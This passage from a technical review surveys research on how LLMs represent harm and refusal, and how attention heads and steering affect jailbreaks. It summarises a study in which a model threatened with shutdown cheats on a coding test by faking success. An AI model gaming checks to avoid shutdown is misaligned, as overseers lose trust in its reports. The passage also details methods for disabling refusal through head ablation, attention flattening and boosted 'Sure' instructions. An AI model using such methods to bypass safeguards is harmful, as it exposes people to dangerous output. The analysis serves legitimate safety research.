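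The gap is probably smaller than it appears. The researchers counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained certain phrases, and a better set of phrases raised the model's detection rate from 45% to 73%. The probe's score may also be too high. Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from cases a physician wrote for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A probe that could only tell these two sources apart would rank a hazard above a benign case about 83% of the time, so some of the actual probe's 98.2% score may reflect writing style.

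*Emotion steering moves cheat* (2026), an independent researcher's report on Gemma-2-2B, describes a similar problem with dishonest behaviour. The model had failed a coding test seven times and faced shutdown if it failed again, but it could cheat by changing a setting that faked success. It cheated in 26% of unsteered runs. Steering with a vector for calm and confidence raised the rate to 44%, and steering with the reverse vector lowered it to 4%. The researcher then trained probes on the model's responses to predict cheating. Subtracting the probes' directions during new runs changed the cheating rate by at most 10 percentage points in five of six comparisons.

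This is weak evidence that the probes had found something the model doesn't use. Each comparison had only 30 to 50 runs, so a 20-point change could have gone unnoticed, and the two AI judges often disagreed about what counted as cheating. Related probes, trained on activations from before the response began, fell to near chance in situations left out of training, apparently because they had learned to recognise the situation instead of the cheating. Adding vectors worked and suppressing probe directions didn't, which the researcher attributes to the type of edit. But the experiment never suppressed the emotion vector in the same way, so the choice of direction could equally explain the difference.

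Other studies have found directions that both predict misconduct and help control it. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), probes detected precursors of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and ablating the corresponding directions reduced the hacking. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) used a probe to detect likely deception before an agent acted, then steered only the flagged runs. Honest outcomes rose above their 50% baseline and peaked at a steering strength of α = 2. At 2.5, dishonesty fell further, but more runs ended in invalid outcomes. The study covers one model family and doesn't isolate the mechanism. These results and the honesty steering of Herbster and colleagues show that a property a probe can detect is sometimes a useful steering target, but engineers have to test each direction.

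### Training the link

If recognition and refusal can come apart, one remedy is to train the model to activate them together. Chua and colleagues do this with HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling). For a harmful prompt, let p_harm and p_ref be the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two directions, each measured at its own token. The training penalty is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

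where m is the minimum similarity they want. If m is 0.4, p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, all of it from the weak refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the penalty discourages both signals. The researchers apply the same idea to the first 32 tokens of the answer, to catch harm that the model fails to recognise in the prompt.

Across four jailbreaks, the average attack success rate fell by a factor of about 4.7 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The trained models also refused fewer harmless requests than the originals. However, the training included ordinary practice at writing refusals, which may account for some of the gain. The formula also rewards each signal separately and does not require one to cause the other. The two directions did become more similar in the trained layers, as one would expect if the coupling had worked.

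That similarity could make the model easier to attack for someone with access to its weights. Deleting one direction might now remove much of the other, and with it the harmfulness signal that survived fine-tuning attacks in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Chua and colleagues considered only attackers who write prompts.

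## How much of refusal depends on a few attention heads?

When a model represents a request as harmful but answers anyway, that information has failed to affect the point where the answer begins. Attention heads may be responsible, because they carry information from the request to that point. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters has roughly a thousand heads. If refusal depended on only a handful, engineers could protect them, but attackers could also disable them. Estimates of how many heads matter vary widely. Disabling one head can make Llama-2 answer most harmful requests, but removing 20 heads from Llama-3 leaves nearly all its refusals in place.

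### Ships and Sahara

The search for safety heads goes back to Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. They score a head by how much its removal changes the model's predictions for the first word of its reply to a harmful request. If p(v) is the original probability of token v, and q(v) is its probability without the head, the Safety Head Important Score, or Ships, is the KL divergence between the two distributions:

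Ships = Σᵥ p(v) · ln[p(v) / q(v)]

Zhou and colleagues reason that any large change is probably a move toward compliance, because a safety-trained model almost always begins its reply to a harmful request with a refusal. But a large change can also be a switch from one refusal to another. Suppose a model starts with "I" (as in "I cannot") 80% of the time, "Sorry" 10% and "Sure" 10%. Removing head A raises "Sure" to 80% and lowers "I" to 10%. Removing head B raises "Sorry" to 80% instead. Both heads score 1.46, although removing B changes only the wording of the refusal. The score can therefore identify candidate heads, but researchers have to check the generated answers to confirm them.

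Zhou and colleagues remove a head in two ways. One is to multiply its value matrix by a tiny number, so that the head writes almost nothing. The other is to multiply its query or key matrix by a tiny number, which makes its attention scores nearly equal, so softmax spreads its attention evenly over every token it can see. The head then still writes to the residual stream, but it writes an average over the whole prompt. If a head had put nine-tenths of its attention on "explosive" in a ten-token request, the second method would reduce that share to one-tenth.

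Flattening the top-scoring head for each request made Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 64% of harmful requests, up from 4%. Vicuna-7B, which comes from the same base model, answered 55%, up from 27%.

To find heads that matter across a whole dataset, the researchers stack the top-layer activations for all its harmful requests into a matrix and use singular value decomposition to find the main directions of variation. They score each head by the total angle those directions turn when the head is removed. Their algorithm, Sahara, picks the head with the largest score, adds whichever other head scores highest in combination with it, and repeats until it has a small group, usually no more than five. The search doesn't generate any answers, so it took 6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 850 hours for methods that do.

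The table shows how much the rate of harmful answers rose, in percentage points, after these heads were removed. In each cell, the first number is for the MaliciousInstruct test set and the second for JailbreakBench.

| Model and type of removal | 1 head | 3 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, attention flattened | 63 / 58 | 72 / 68 | 66 / 63 |
| Llama-2, output scaled to near zero | 1 / −1 | 2 / −1 | 3 / 0 |
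| Vicuna, attention flattened | 13 / 24 | 9 / 41 | 9 / 36 |
| Vicuna, output scaled to near zero | 11 / 16 | 10 / 4 | 14 / 5 |

In Llama-2, one head in layer 2 stood out, and most of the other 1,023 made little difference on their own. Changing more than three heads reduced the effect because the model started to write nonsense, which the researchers counted as harmless. Some of the sharp contrast between flattening and scaling may come from the choice of heads, since the two methods gave almost entirely different top-ten lists.

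The scoring and the prompts also affect these figures. An answer counted as harmful if it was long enough, didn't repeat itself and contained none of a list of phrases. The list included "However" and "In fact", which could appear in a harmful answer, while an evasive reply that met all three conditions would count as harmful. The main tests used a bare query-and-answer format with no system prompt. In Llama-2's official format, with its default system prompt, flattening raised the rate from 0 to a little over 30%, which is still a large effect for such a small edit but about half the headline figure.

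Zhou and colleagues also put the base model's attention weights, from before safety training, into the safety-trained Llama-2, and the model remained nearly as safe. Safety training may therefore have left this head mostly unchanged and taught other parts of the model to use what the head already extracted from the prompt. That would explain why flattening the head's attention does so much damage, since the rest of the model would still rely on a head that no longer picked out the dangerous words.

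*ASGuard* (2025) re-ran Sahara and found that it was good at identifying heads involved in safety generally, but less often found the heads specific to a jailbreak that rewrites requests in the past tense.

### A gate head and its amplifiers

Frank's work on political censorship showed that models that detect a topic equally well can respond to it differently, but it didn't locate the components responsible. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) looks for them in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. The experiments use 120 pairs of prompts that differ mainly in sensitivity. In one pair, the first prompt asks what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the second asks what happened at the Berlin Wall that year. Another set pairs harmful requests with harmless ones.

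Frank starts with direct logit attribution, which measures how far each head's output pushes the final word scores toward refusal and away from an ordinary answer. In Qwen3-8B, the heads that push hardest are near the end of the model. Head 17 in layer 17, which Frank later calls the gate, ranks 292nd out of 1,152.

The next test, a directional intervention, subtracts five times the component of one head's activation that lies along the direction representing sensitive content. This reverses the signal instead of just removing it. Frank then checks whether the ordinary answer becomes more likely after the sensitive prompt. Intervening on a head in layer 22 had the largest effect, closing 8.8% of the gap between the two prompts. The gate ranked sixth, at 1.8%.

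Activation interchange swaps one head's activations between the two prompts of a pair. Let ℓ(s) be the average negative log-probability per token of the ordinary answer after the sensitive prompt, and ℓ(c) the same quantity after the control. Then:

gap = ℓ(s) − ℓ(c)

necessity = [ℓ(s) − ℓ(s, with the head's activations from c)] / gap

sufficiency = [ℓ(c, with the head's activations from s) − ℓ(c)] / gap

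For example, if ℓ(s) is 3, ℓ(c) is 1, and swapping in the control activations lowers ℓ(s) to 2.9, the head's necessity is 0.1/2, or 5%. A head that scores high on both measures is a candidate for starting the refusal. One that scores high only on necessity looks more like an amplifier, which strengthens a signal that started elsewhere.

Finally, Frank sets the gate's output to zero and repeats the attribution for selected later heads. If those heads now contribute less to refusal, they depended on the gate.

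| Model | Gate candidate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

These effects are small but unlikely to be chance, at least in Qwen3, where none of 10,000 random reshufflings of signs produced a joint score as high as the gate's. But Frank tested only ten candidates there by interchange, so a better gate could exist among the other heads. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, removing the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for random heads at similar depths. In each of the three models, one later head pushed harder toward refusal after the gate was removed.

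Attribution misses the gate because it counts only what a head contributes directly to the output. Suppose a gate writes a signal that has no effect on word scores by itself, and five later heads each add 2 units toward refusal when they detect that signal. Attribution gives each later head 2 and the gate 0, yet removing the gate eliminates all 10 units, while removing one later head eliminates only 2. In the real circuit, the later heads lose only part of their contribution without the gate. Feed-forward blocks also supply about 23% of the direct push toward refusal on the varied political prompts.

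Qwen3's attention patterns fit this account. On politically sensitive prompts, the gate attends mainly to the sensitive word, while the amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position tokens. When Frank rewrote the prompts in a letter-substitution cipher, the signal the gate reads weakened by 66% in Qwen3, 88% in Phi-4-mini and 70% in Gemma.

### What happens to the written answers

Frank tested whether these internal effects also affect the written answers by intervening on different groups of heads in Phi-4-mini and generating answers to harmful requests. Two people labelled 198 of the answers without knowing which condition each came from. They agreed on 194, and a third person decided the other four.

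| Heads changed in Phi-4-mini | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| Gate head only | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
| Ten top heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| Mixed group of 26 heads across several layers | 14 of 33 |

Disabling the gate alone had almost no visible effect, although 33 answers per condition are too few to rule out a drop of up to 15 percentage points. Intervening on ten heads across layers removed three-quarters of the refusals. Intervening on the larger group of 26 removed fewer, perhaps because it included some heads that work against refusal. Phi-4-mini's refusals therefore seem to depend on a fairly small group of heads spread over several layers rather than on a single head.

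The evidence for this group is weaker because none of the six conditions changed ten random heads as a control. The labels also record only whether the model refused, so an answer that counts as a non-refusal may still be useless to an attacker.

The effect was much weaker in Gemma-2-2B, where intervening on all the identified bands of heads at once reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, by automatic scoring. Yet Gemma's gate had the highest necessity score of the three models, and two of its three later heads depended on it. A circuit can therefore score well on internal measures and still have little control over the answer.

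Single heads may also matter less in larger models. Frank compared a smaller and a larger model in each of four families, and the strongest single-head directional effect was always weaker in the larger one, by a factor of 1.3 in Qwen3 to about 57 in Qwen2.5. The comparison depends on one procedure for selecting heads and directions, so it doesn't establish a general rule, but it is a reason not to extrapolate from the smallest models.

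Other searches for a single decisive head have failed. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) replaced the activations of individual heads in Qwen2.5-7B, trying both to suppress refusal and to restore it. Neither changed the model's behaviour, though replacing the activations of a whole layer did. No single head could restore an explicit refusal in any of the model families it tested. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) zeroed each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B without losing any refusals. It also found that removing whole attention layers made the model write gibberish, which at first looked like a loss of refusal.

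### Heads that work against refusal

Some heads push a model away from refusing, so removing them could make it safer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found such heads in reasoning models. They trained a probe to predict refusal from the activations and applied it at every token of the prompt and the reasoning. In models with poor safety records, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the reasoning and stayed high, then dropped sharply over the short, fixed sequence of tokens that closes the reasoning just before the answer. The drop didn't occur on harmless prompts, so the researchers suspected that some heads were suppressing refusal by bringing in information from earlier in the text.

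To find them, they took what each head adds to the residual stream at the drop, Δh, and gave the probe that vector alone:

score = w · Δh + b

Here w and b are the probe's weights and bias. A low score means the head pushes against refusal. Like Frank's direct attribution, this measure finds only heads whose own output opposes refusal, so it would miss an earlier head that activates them.

The lowest-scoring heads were few and mostly in the deeper layers. Removing about 3% of heads reduced harmful answers to below 10%. For comparison, two unmodified models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 31 to 32% of JailbreakBench prompts, and to 19% and 38% of the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak. Removing many heads can make the text collapse, so the method rescales the remaining output to keep its size stable.

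This is the clearest case for head removal as a safety control, since it makes a model refuse more without adding a refusal vector. But the measure of success was the number of answers that LlamaGuard-4, a safety classifier, labeled harmful, and an incoherent answer isn't harmful. Damage to the model could therefore be mistaken for better safety, just as gibberish was mistaken for lost refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

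Yin, Leong and colleagues don't recommend the method for practical use. They point out that one activation can carry information for several tasks, so removing a head may harm unrelated abilities. They also expect self-repair to limit the benefit, and note that existing software isn't built for this kind of intervention. Their analysis covers attention heads but leaves feed-forward blocks largely unexplored.

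They prefer to fine-tune the model on the examples where the predicted refusal drops furthest. This ordinary training fixed the problem better than using the heads, which were still useful for diagnosing it. With 700 such examples, harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell to 5% and 3% in the two distilled models, close to the 2.5% and 1% from training on the full set of about 40,000.

Multiple-choice questions provide a smaller example of heads that compete with refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) tested models on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B often refused them in open form but almost never when it had to choose A, B, C or D. On questions that the model usually refused in open form, removing the ten heads that pushed hardest toward an answer letter lowered the probability of the correct letter from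 0.77 to about 0.65. It also raised the probability of a word that typically starts a refusal, such as "I", from below 0.01 to about 0.05.

Removing random heads from the same layers changed little, so the competition seems real. But 0.05 is still far from a refusal, and the effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B. Either the multiple-choice format also suppresses refusal in other ways, or Epifantsev and colleagues removed too few of the heads involved.

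### Heads that jailbreaks suppress

Testing a model on harmful requests without a jailbreak may not show which heads fail during an attack. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) compares each head's activity on harmless requests, on harmful requests that the model refused, and on successful jailbreak versions of those harmful requests. It traces the refusal direction backwards through the value and output matrices to find what each earlier head would have to write to contribute to it.

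Llama-3-8B had 21 attention heads, and Llama-2-7B had 20, that responded to plain harmful requests but were suppressed by jailbreaks. Most were in the first four layers. Another 17 heads in Llama-3-8B and 19 in Llama-2-7B, mainly in the middle layers, responded even more strongly to jailbreaks than to plain requests. The words of the original request affected both groups similarly, but the words the jailbreak added pushed them in opposite directions. This adds detail to the failures described earlier, in which a model's harmfulness signal survives but the model doesn't refuse.

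Yin, Han and Li tested the suppressed heads by changing them on plain harmful requests, which the unedited models almost never answered. Changing eight heads raised the attack success rate to 95% in Llama-3 and 82% in Llama-2. Changing all of them raised it to 99.5% and 84%, while the same edit to an equal number of random heads gave only 4% and 10%. In the examples the researchers inspected, the answers stayed coherent and on topic.

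It would be easy to read this as proof that refusal depends on eight heads, but the experiment did not remove any. If o is a head's output at the end of the instruction and r is its share of the refusal direction, the edit was

o′ = o − 0.8r

Suppose a head normally contributes 0.3 units toward refusal. Removing it leaves 0, but subtracting 0.8 leaves −0.5, so the head now pushes against refusal. Across eight such heads, removal takes away 2.4 units and subtraction takes away 6.4. By the definitions used here, subtraction is a content intervention aimed at particular heads. It shows that these heads are an effective place to weaken refusal, but not that the model would stop refusing without them. The researchers say that real attacks may also work in other ways.

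The results for the other group of heads are more encouraging for monitoring. Removing these heads reduced the average strength of mid-layer activity under attack by 14 to 18%, so they contribute part of the surviving harm signal. A detector that reads a wider set of such signals, with no training, scored 0.888 with Llama-3-8B on a combined measure of accuracy (F1) over ten test sets, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, a model trained for the task. The detector scored lower with some other models, including 0.752 with Llama-2.

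### Why the results differ

Removing more heads weakens refusal more, but even a search designed to break refusal doesn't always succeed with heads alone. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used gradient descent to train on-off masks for Llama-3.1-8B, to find the smallest set of components whose removal stops the model from refusing harmful requests but leaves its other abilities intact. The original model answered 0.8% of the harmful test prompts.

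| Components removed | Share removed | Harmful prompts answered | Fall in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads only | 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 10.4 points |
| Neurons only | 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 5.5 points |
| Heads and neurons | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 5.5 points |

The heads-only mask removed about 91 of 1,024 heads, did the most damage to general knowledge and was the least effective. Whole heads seem too coarse a unit for isolating refusal in this model. Attention could still be the main route, because Yu and colleagues count individual outputs within attention as neurons.

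At the other extreme, *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) zeroed up to 20 safety heads in Mistral, Llama-3 and Gemma, and each model lost at most one of its 39 to 50 original refusals. The table compares this result with the others for Llama models.

| Source | Model | Heads changed | Type of change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 1 | Attention flattened | Harmful answers up 58 to 63 points |
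| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 1 | Output scaled to near zero | Harmful answers changed by 1 point |
| *Attention Is Where You Attack* | Llama-3 | Up to 20 | Output zeroed | At most 1 of 49 refusals lost |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | About 91 | Output zeroed | Harmful answers up from 0.8% to 60% |
| Yin, Han and Li | Llama-3-8B | 8 | Refusal signal subtracted | Harmful answers up from 0 to 95% |

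Some of the variation comes from the model. Llama-2 appears unusually dependent on a few heads, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues finding four prominent ones before they trained safety into more heads. Vicuna shares Llama-2's base model and many of its safety heads, yet flattening its top head had a much smaller effect. Dependence on a few heads can therefore differ even between models with the same base, so a count from one model is weak evidence about another.

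A head's rank also depends on the ranking method, so two lists can disagree without either being wrong. Ships gives high ranks to heads that change the model's predictions in any way. Direct attribution gives them to late heads that write toward refusal, and can miss an early gate. Comparing plain requests with jailbreaks identifies the heads that attacks suppress, while a learned mask identifies sets of components that break refusal when masked together.

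The number of heads matters too, though not in a simple way. In experiments that only switched heads off in Llama-3 models, removing 20 had almost no effect, Huang and colleagues got some harmful answers by masking 50, and removing 91 broke most refusals. This is roughly what we would expect if many heads contributed to refusal and others could compensate for a few missing ones. But each experiment ranked the heads differently, so the trend is only suggestive, and in Phi-4-mini ten heads were enough to remove most refusals.

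The type of change seems to explain the largest differences. Zeroing a head's output removes the information it supplies, but the model can often manage with what the other heads provide. Flattening a head's attention makes it supply misleading information, and subtracting a refusal signal makes its output work against refusal. Both changes are stronger than removal, so they can succeed on far fewer heads.

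### Removing heads and redirecting them

Removing the heads identified in *Attention Is Where You Attack* gave a null result, but changing what they attended to had a much larger effect. The model can apparently refuse without these heads, but redirecting their attention can still interfere with refusal.

If engineers zero each head in turn and every refusal survives, they have shown that the model can tolerate the loss of any one head, but not that it can tolerate a head that keeps running and attends to the wrong words. The redirection test is more relevant to an attacker who can only write prompts, because such an attacker can't delete a head, but every prompt changes what the heads attend to.

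Deleting an attention head that an attack exploits might protect the model from that attack, because the head would no longer be there to redirect. But the same head may be useful on ordinary prompts, and the attack might succeed through other heads. Correcting the head's input instead would preserve its other functions.

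## Attention allocation: changing what the model reads

One way to correct what an attention head reads is to raise its attention weight on chosen tokens, such as those of a safety instruction. The head keeps running, and the only change is how much it copies from each token. Unlike a steering vector, reweighting can't add information that is missing from the prompt, so the prompt must already contain the instruction.

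### Raising a token's share

The method goes back to PASTA (post-hoc attention steering), which Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, built so that users could emphasise part of a prompt. The user marks some tokens. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weight a of every other token by a small factor c, then divides all the weights by their new total C so that they sum to one again:

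a′ⱼ = aⱼ / C if token j is marked, and a′ⱼ = c · aⱼ / C otherwise

Suppose a head gives 10% of its attention to a word in a safety instruction, and 60% and 30% to two words of the user's request. Multiplying the request words' weights by c = 0.01, the value Zhang and colleagues used, reduces them to 0.006 and 0.003, while the instruction word stays at 0.1. Dividing each weight by their total, 0.109, gives the instruction word 91.7% and the request words 5.5% and 2.8%, still in a two-to-one ratio.

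To choose the heads, the researchers steered each one separately on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks and kept those that ranked high on all four. In LLaMA-7B, steering 50 to 100 heads worked best, and steering every head worked less well. The tasks tested reading and instruction-following, not safety. LLaMA-7B's average score rose from 67% with an ordinary prompt to 95% with steering, or to 86% when the heads were chosen without examples from the task being tested. Putting asterisks around the important text instead lowered the score to 49%.

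PASTA could also make a model follow an instruction at the expense of the rest of the prompt. In one task, the model read a short biography and had to give the person's occupation in JSON. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, produced valid JSON 91.5% of the time with PASTA, up from 28.8%. But it gave the right occupation only 18.6% of the time, down from 25.1%.

Two methods from 2025 dispense with head selection. SpotLight, from *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025), intervenes only when the instruction's share of attention falls below a target. InstABoost, from Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, adds a constant B to the score of every instruction token, in every head and layer, before softmax:

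s′ⱼ = sⱼ + B if token j belongs to the instruction

This multiplies the token's weight by M = e^B before the weights are rescaled. PASTA's setting corresponds to M = 100, while InstABoost uses values up to 20. The table applies each rule to the three-word example.

| Rule | Instruction word | First request word | Second request word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| PASTA, c = 0.01 | 91.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
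| InstABoost, M = 5 | 35.7% | 42.9% | 21.4% |
| SpotLight, target 30% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Guardieiro and colleagues write SpotLight's rule as multiplying the instruction's weight by its target share divided by its current share, a ratio of 3 here. Rescaling then leaves the instruction slightly short of its target.

They also analyse how much protection a boost gives, using a simplified model in which attention selects logical rules. If m of the rules that currently apply come from the instruction and k from the rest of the text, a boost increases the influence that competing text needs to override the instruction by a factor of about

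(m·e^B + k) / (m + k)

With five rules on each side and e^B = 5, the factor is 3. With five instruction rules and 495 others, it is 1.04. If real models behave similarly, a fixed boost would protect an instruction much less in a long conversation, which also gives an attacker more opportunities. A larger B would help, but would also suppress details of the request that the model needs to answer it.

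### Boosting compared with steering vectors

Guardieiro and colleagues compared InstABoost with plain prompting, PASTA, SpotLight and five kinds of steering vector on 15 tasks. These are some of the success rates for Llama-3-8B, in percent. The vector column gives the highest rate among the five kinds of steering vector for each row.

| Task | Instruction alone | Best vector method | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
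|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express a given emotion (average of six) | 69 | 53 | 82 | 93 | 88 |
| Complete a toxic prompt politely | 64 | 48 | 58 | 58 | 62 |
| Choose the true answer (TruthfulQA) | 73 | 69 | 66 | 73 | 73 |
| Comply with harmful requests (AdvBench) | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| Comply with harmful requests (JailbreakBench) | 0 | 43 | 0 | 7 | 52 |

Boosting attention to the instruction clearly helped with emotions. On toxicity and truthfulness, the two tasks closest to a safety application, it did no better than the instruction alone. Gemma-7B showed the same pattern, scoring 59% on toxicity with the instruction alone and 54% with the boost.

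The harmful-request tasks test boosting as an attack. The boosted instruction was to begin with "Sure" and answer even if the response might be harmful, so the gains show that boosting can strengthen bad instructions as well as good ones. The size of the effect is uncertain, because an output counted as a success if Llama Guard classified it as harmful. In one sample, the boosted model was asked for a tutorial on hacking a bank's database and wrote only that it was a malicious actor who wanted to do so. A random steering vector scored 82.5% across the two tasks, higher than any method designed for the purpose, so a strong enough disturbance may be sufficient for a high score.

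The comparison may also understate what vectors can do. Removing the refusal direction worked on 65% of AdvBench requests but only 2% of JailbreakBench requests, a much weaker effect than Arditi and colleagues found. The researchers also tuned InstABoost's strength for each task but ran PASTA with fixed settings.

The methods failed in different ways. Strong steering vectors damaged fluency. When asked to define art in a sad tone, a model steered with a difference-in-means vector at α = 0.6 repeated phrases about loss and grief until the text made no sense. With SpotLight at a target of 40%, the model wrote readable sentences about its sadness but never mentioned art. With InstABoost, it stayed on topic even at M = 19, though its fluency rating fell from 2 to 1 on a two-point scale. Attention boosting typically fails by losing track of the question, so an evaluation that checks only fluency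 would miss it.

### Using attention for safety

*Attention Slipping* (2025) suggests that attention matters for jailbreaks. The model's attention gradually moved away from the unsafe part of the request as three kinds of attack progressed, including optimised suffixes and long lists of examples. The proposed defence, Attention Sharpening, divides the attention scores on the user's prompt by a temperature below one, which exaggerates the differences between them. It adds no computing time or memory.

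However, sharpening favours whichever phrase already has the most attention, whether or not it is unsafe. A temperature of 0.5 squares the attention weights before rescaling them. If an unsafe phrase has 60% of a head's attention and two other phrases have 30% and 10%, the unsafe phrase's share rises to 78%. If the attack has reduced that share to 10%, and the other phrases have 60% and 30%, sharpening cuts it further, to 2%. The defence should therefore work best in heads where the unsafe phrase still gets the most attention.

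Strengthening a safety instruction may also make a model refuse too much. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) deleted a one-sentence safety instruction from the prompt of Gemma 3 1B. The attack success rate rose from 13.8% to 26.5%, while over-refusal fell from 19.6% to 11.6%. The instruction had made the model safer but also caused unnecessary refusals, and boosting it on every request could increase both effects.

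Their remedy is to make the instruction's influence depend on the request. For the last token of the prompt, they compare the activation entering a feed-forward block with the instruction, A_safe, and without it, A_clean:

λ = (A_safe · A_clean) / ‖A_clean‖²

A λ near 1 usually means the instruction has little effect. Dherin and colleagues optimise the instruction, or a suffix added to it, to raise λ on harmful requests and keep it near 1 on harmless ones. Some of the resulting instructions reduced both attacks and over-refusal. This method edits the prompt instead of the attention weights, and they didn't compare it with boosting. An attention boost could use the same principle, with a large B for suspicious requests and none for the rest, but it would then depend on a trigger, as conditional steering vectors do.

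### When a steering vector moves attention

Attention can also shift when nobody intends it to. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied query-space steering, in which engineers add a steering vector r to a head's query q:

q′ = q + αr

If kⱼ is the key of token j and d is the head's dimension, the token's score changes by

δⱼ = α(r · kⱼ) / √d

Softmax cancels any change that is the same for every score, so steering works only if it raises some tokens' scores relative to others. This report classes the method as a pathway intervention because its immediate effect is entirely on how the head distributes attention across tokens, even though it resembles an ordinary steering vector.

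Luo and colleagues looked for the attention shifts that do damage. For each attention head, they defined a focus set, the smallest group of tokens that receives 80% of its attention, and called the rest the tail. The focus set usually held about 15 tokens or fewer. Steering often moved attention from the focus set to the tail, and stronger steering moved more.

Blocking every shift would not solve the problem. When the researchers removed the main directions in which keys vary, much as AlphaSteer does for activations on benign prompts, the model's abilities recovered but the steering effect largely disappeared. Their method, SKOP (Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections), therefore blocks only shifts between the focus set and the tail. It has four steps:

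1. Run the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary examples and record each head's focus and tail tokens.
2. Subtract tail keys from focus keys to get difference vectors Δk, and average their outer products to form a matrix Σ = E[Δk Δkᵀ].
3. Find the top eigenvectors of Σ, enough to cover 90% of its total, and remove the part of r that lies along them.
4. Use the corrected vector only in the 20% of heads with the highest risk score, rᵀΣr / ‖r‖², and the original vector elsewhere.

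A small example shows what the projection preserves. Let two focus tokens have keys (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), and let a tail token have key (0, 0). Subtracting the tail key from each focus key gives (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), so Σ is diagonal, with entries 4 and 0.25. Its first eigenvector, (1, 0), accounts for 94% of the sum of these entries. If r = (−1, 2), the projection sets the first entry to zero, giving (0, 2). The table takes α as 1 and omits the division by √d.

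| Vector added to the query | Score changes | Focus token 1 | Focus token 2 | Tail token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Original, (−1, 2) | −1, −3, 0 | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Corrected, (0, 2) | +1, −1, 0 | 76% | 10% | 14% |

The original vector cuts the focus set's share of attention from 80% to about 46%. The corrected vector still changes what the head reads, but mostly by shifting attention from one focus token to the other.

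### How much capability the projection saves

Luo and colleagues compared SKOP with ordinary query-space steering in Llama-3.1-8B. The power-seeking score runs from 1 to 4, and the other figures are percentages.

| Measure | Unsteered | Query steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking score, when steered toward it | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| TruthfulQA, when steered toward truth | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
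| Instruction-following (IFBench) | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

SKOP kept nearly all the steering effect and most of the capability. Ordinary steering lost more capability than a cautious engineer would accept, because the researchers chose the strength that steered best without limiting side effects. The setup also matters for inference-time intervention, which has a reputation for preserving general ability. It reduced the GSM8K score to 20.6% here, but Luo and colleagues applied it to every head instead of a selected few.

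The model's mistakes fit this explanation. In a separate test on 100 GSM8K problems, power-seeking steering lowered accuracy from 75% to 53%, and 11% of the steered model's answers wrongly stated that the problem lacked necessary information. For example, one problem gave the cost of a pizza delivery as $15, but the model answered that the cost was not provided. With SKOP, accuracy was 70% and 1% of answers contained this error. These errors can account for at most half of the 22-point loss, though subtler attention failures may explain more of it.

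The best evidence comes from a control for the strength of the intervention. SKOP removes part of each vector, which shortens it, and a weaker push would do less damage anyway. The researchers therefore shortened the original vectors in the same heads to match SKOP's, keeping their direction. Both versions scored about 64% on TruthfulQA, but average accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K was 36.4% with the shortened vectors and 62.6% with SKOP, compared with 72.9% for the unsteered model. This suggests that the direction of the attention shift matters a great deal, although SKOP still loses about 10 points.

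The benefit extended to long prompts. In a test that hides a fact in 16,000 tokens of text, the unsteered model retrieved the fact 97.8% of the time. Steering the model to put its answers in quotation marks cut this rate to 72.6%, while SKOP kept it at 88.2%. The test covered only one model and one formatting instruction.

### Does refusal steering need the attention shift?

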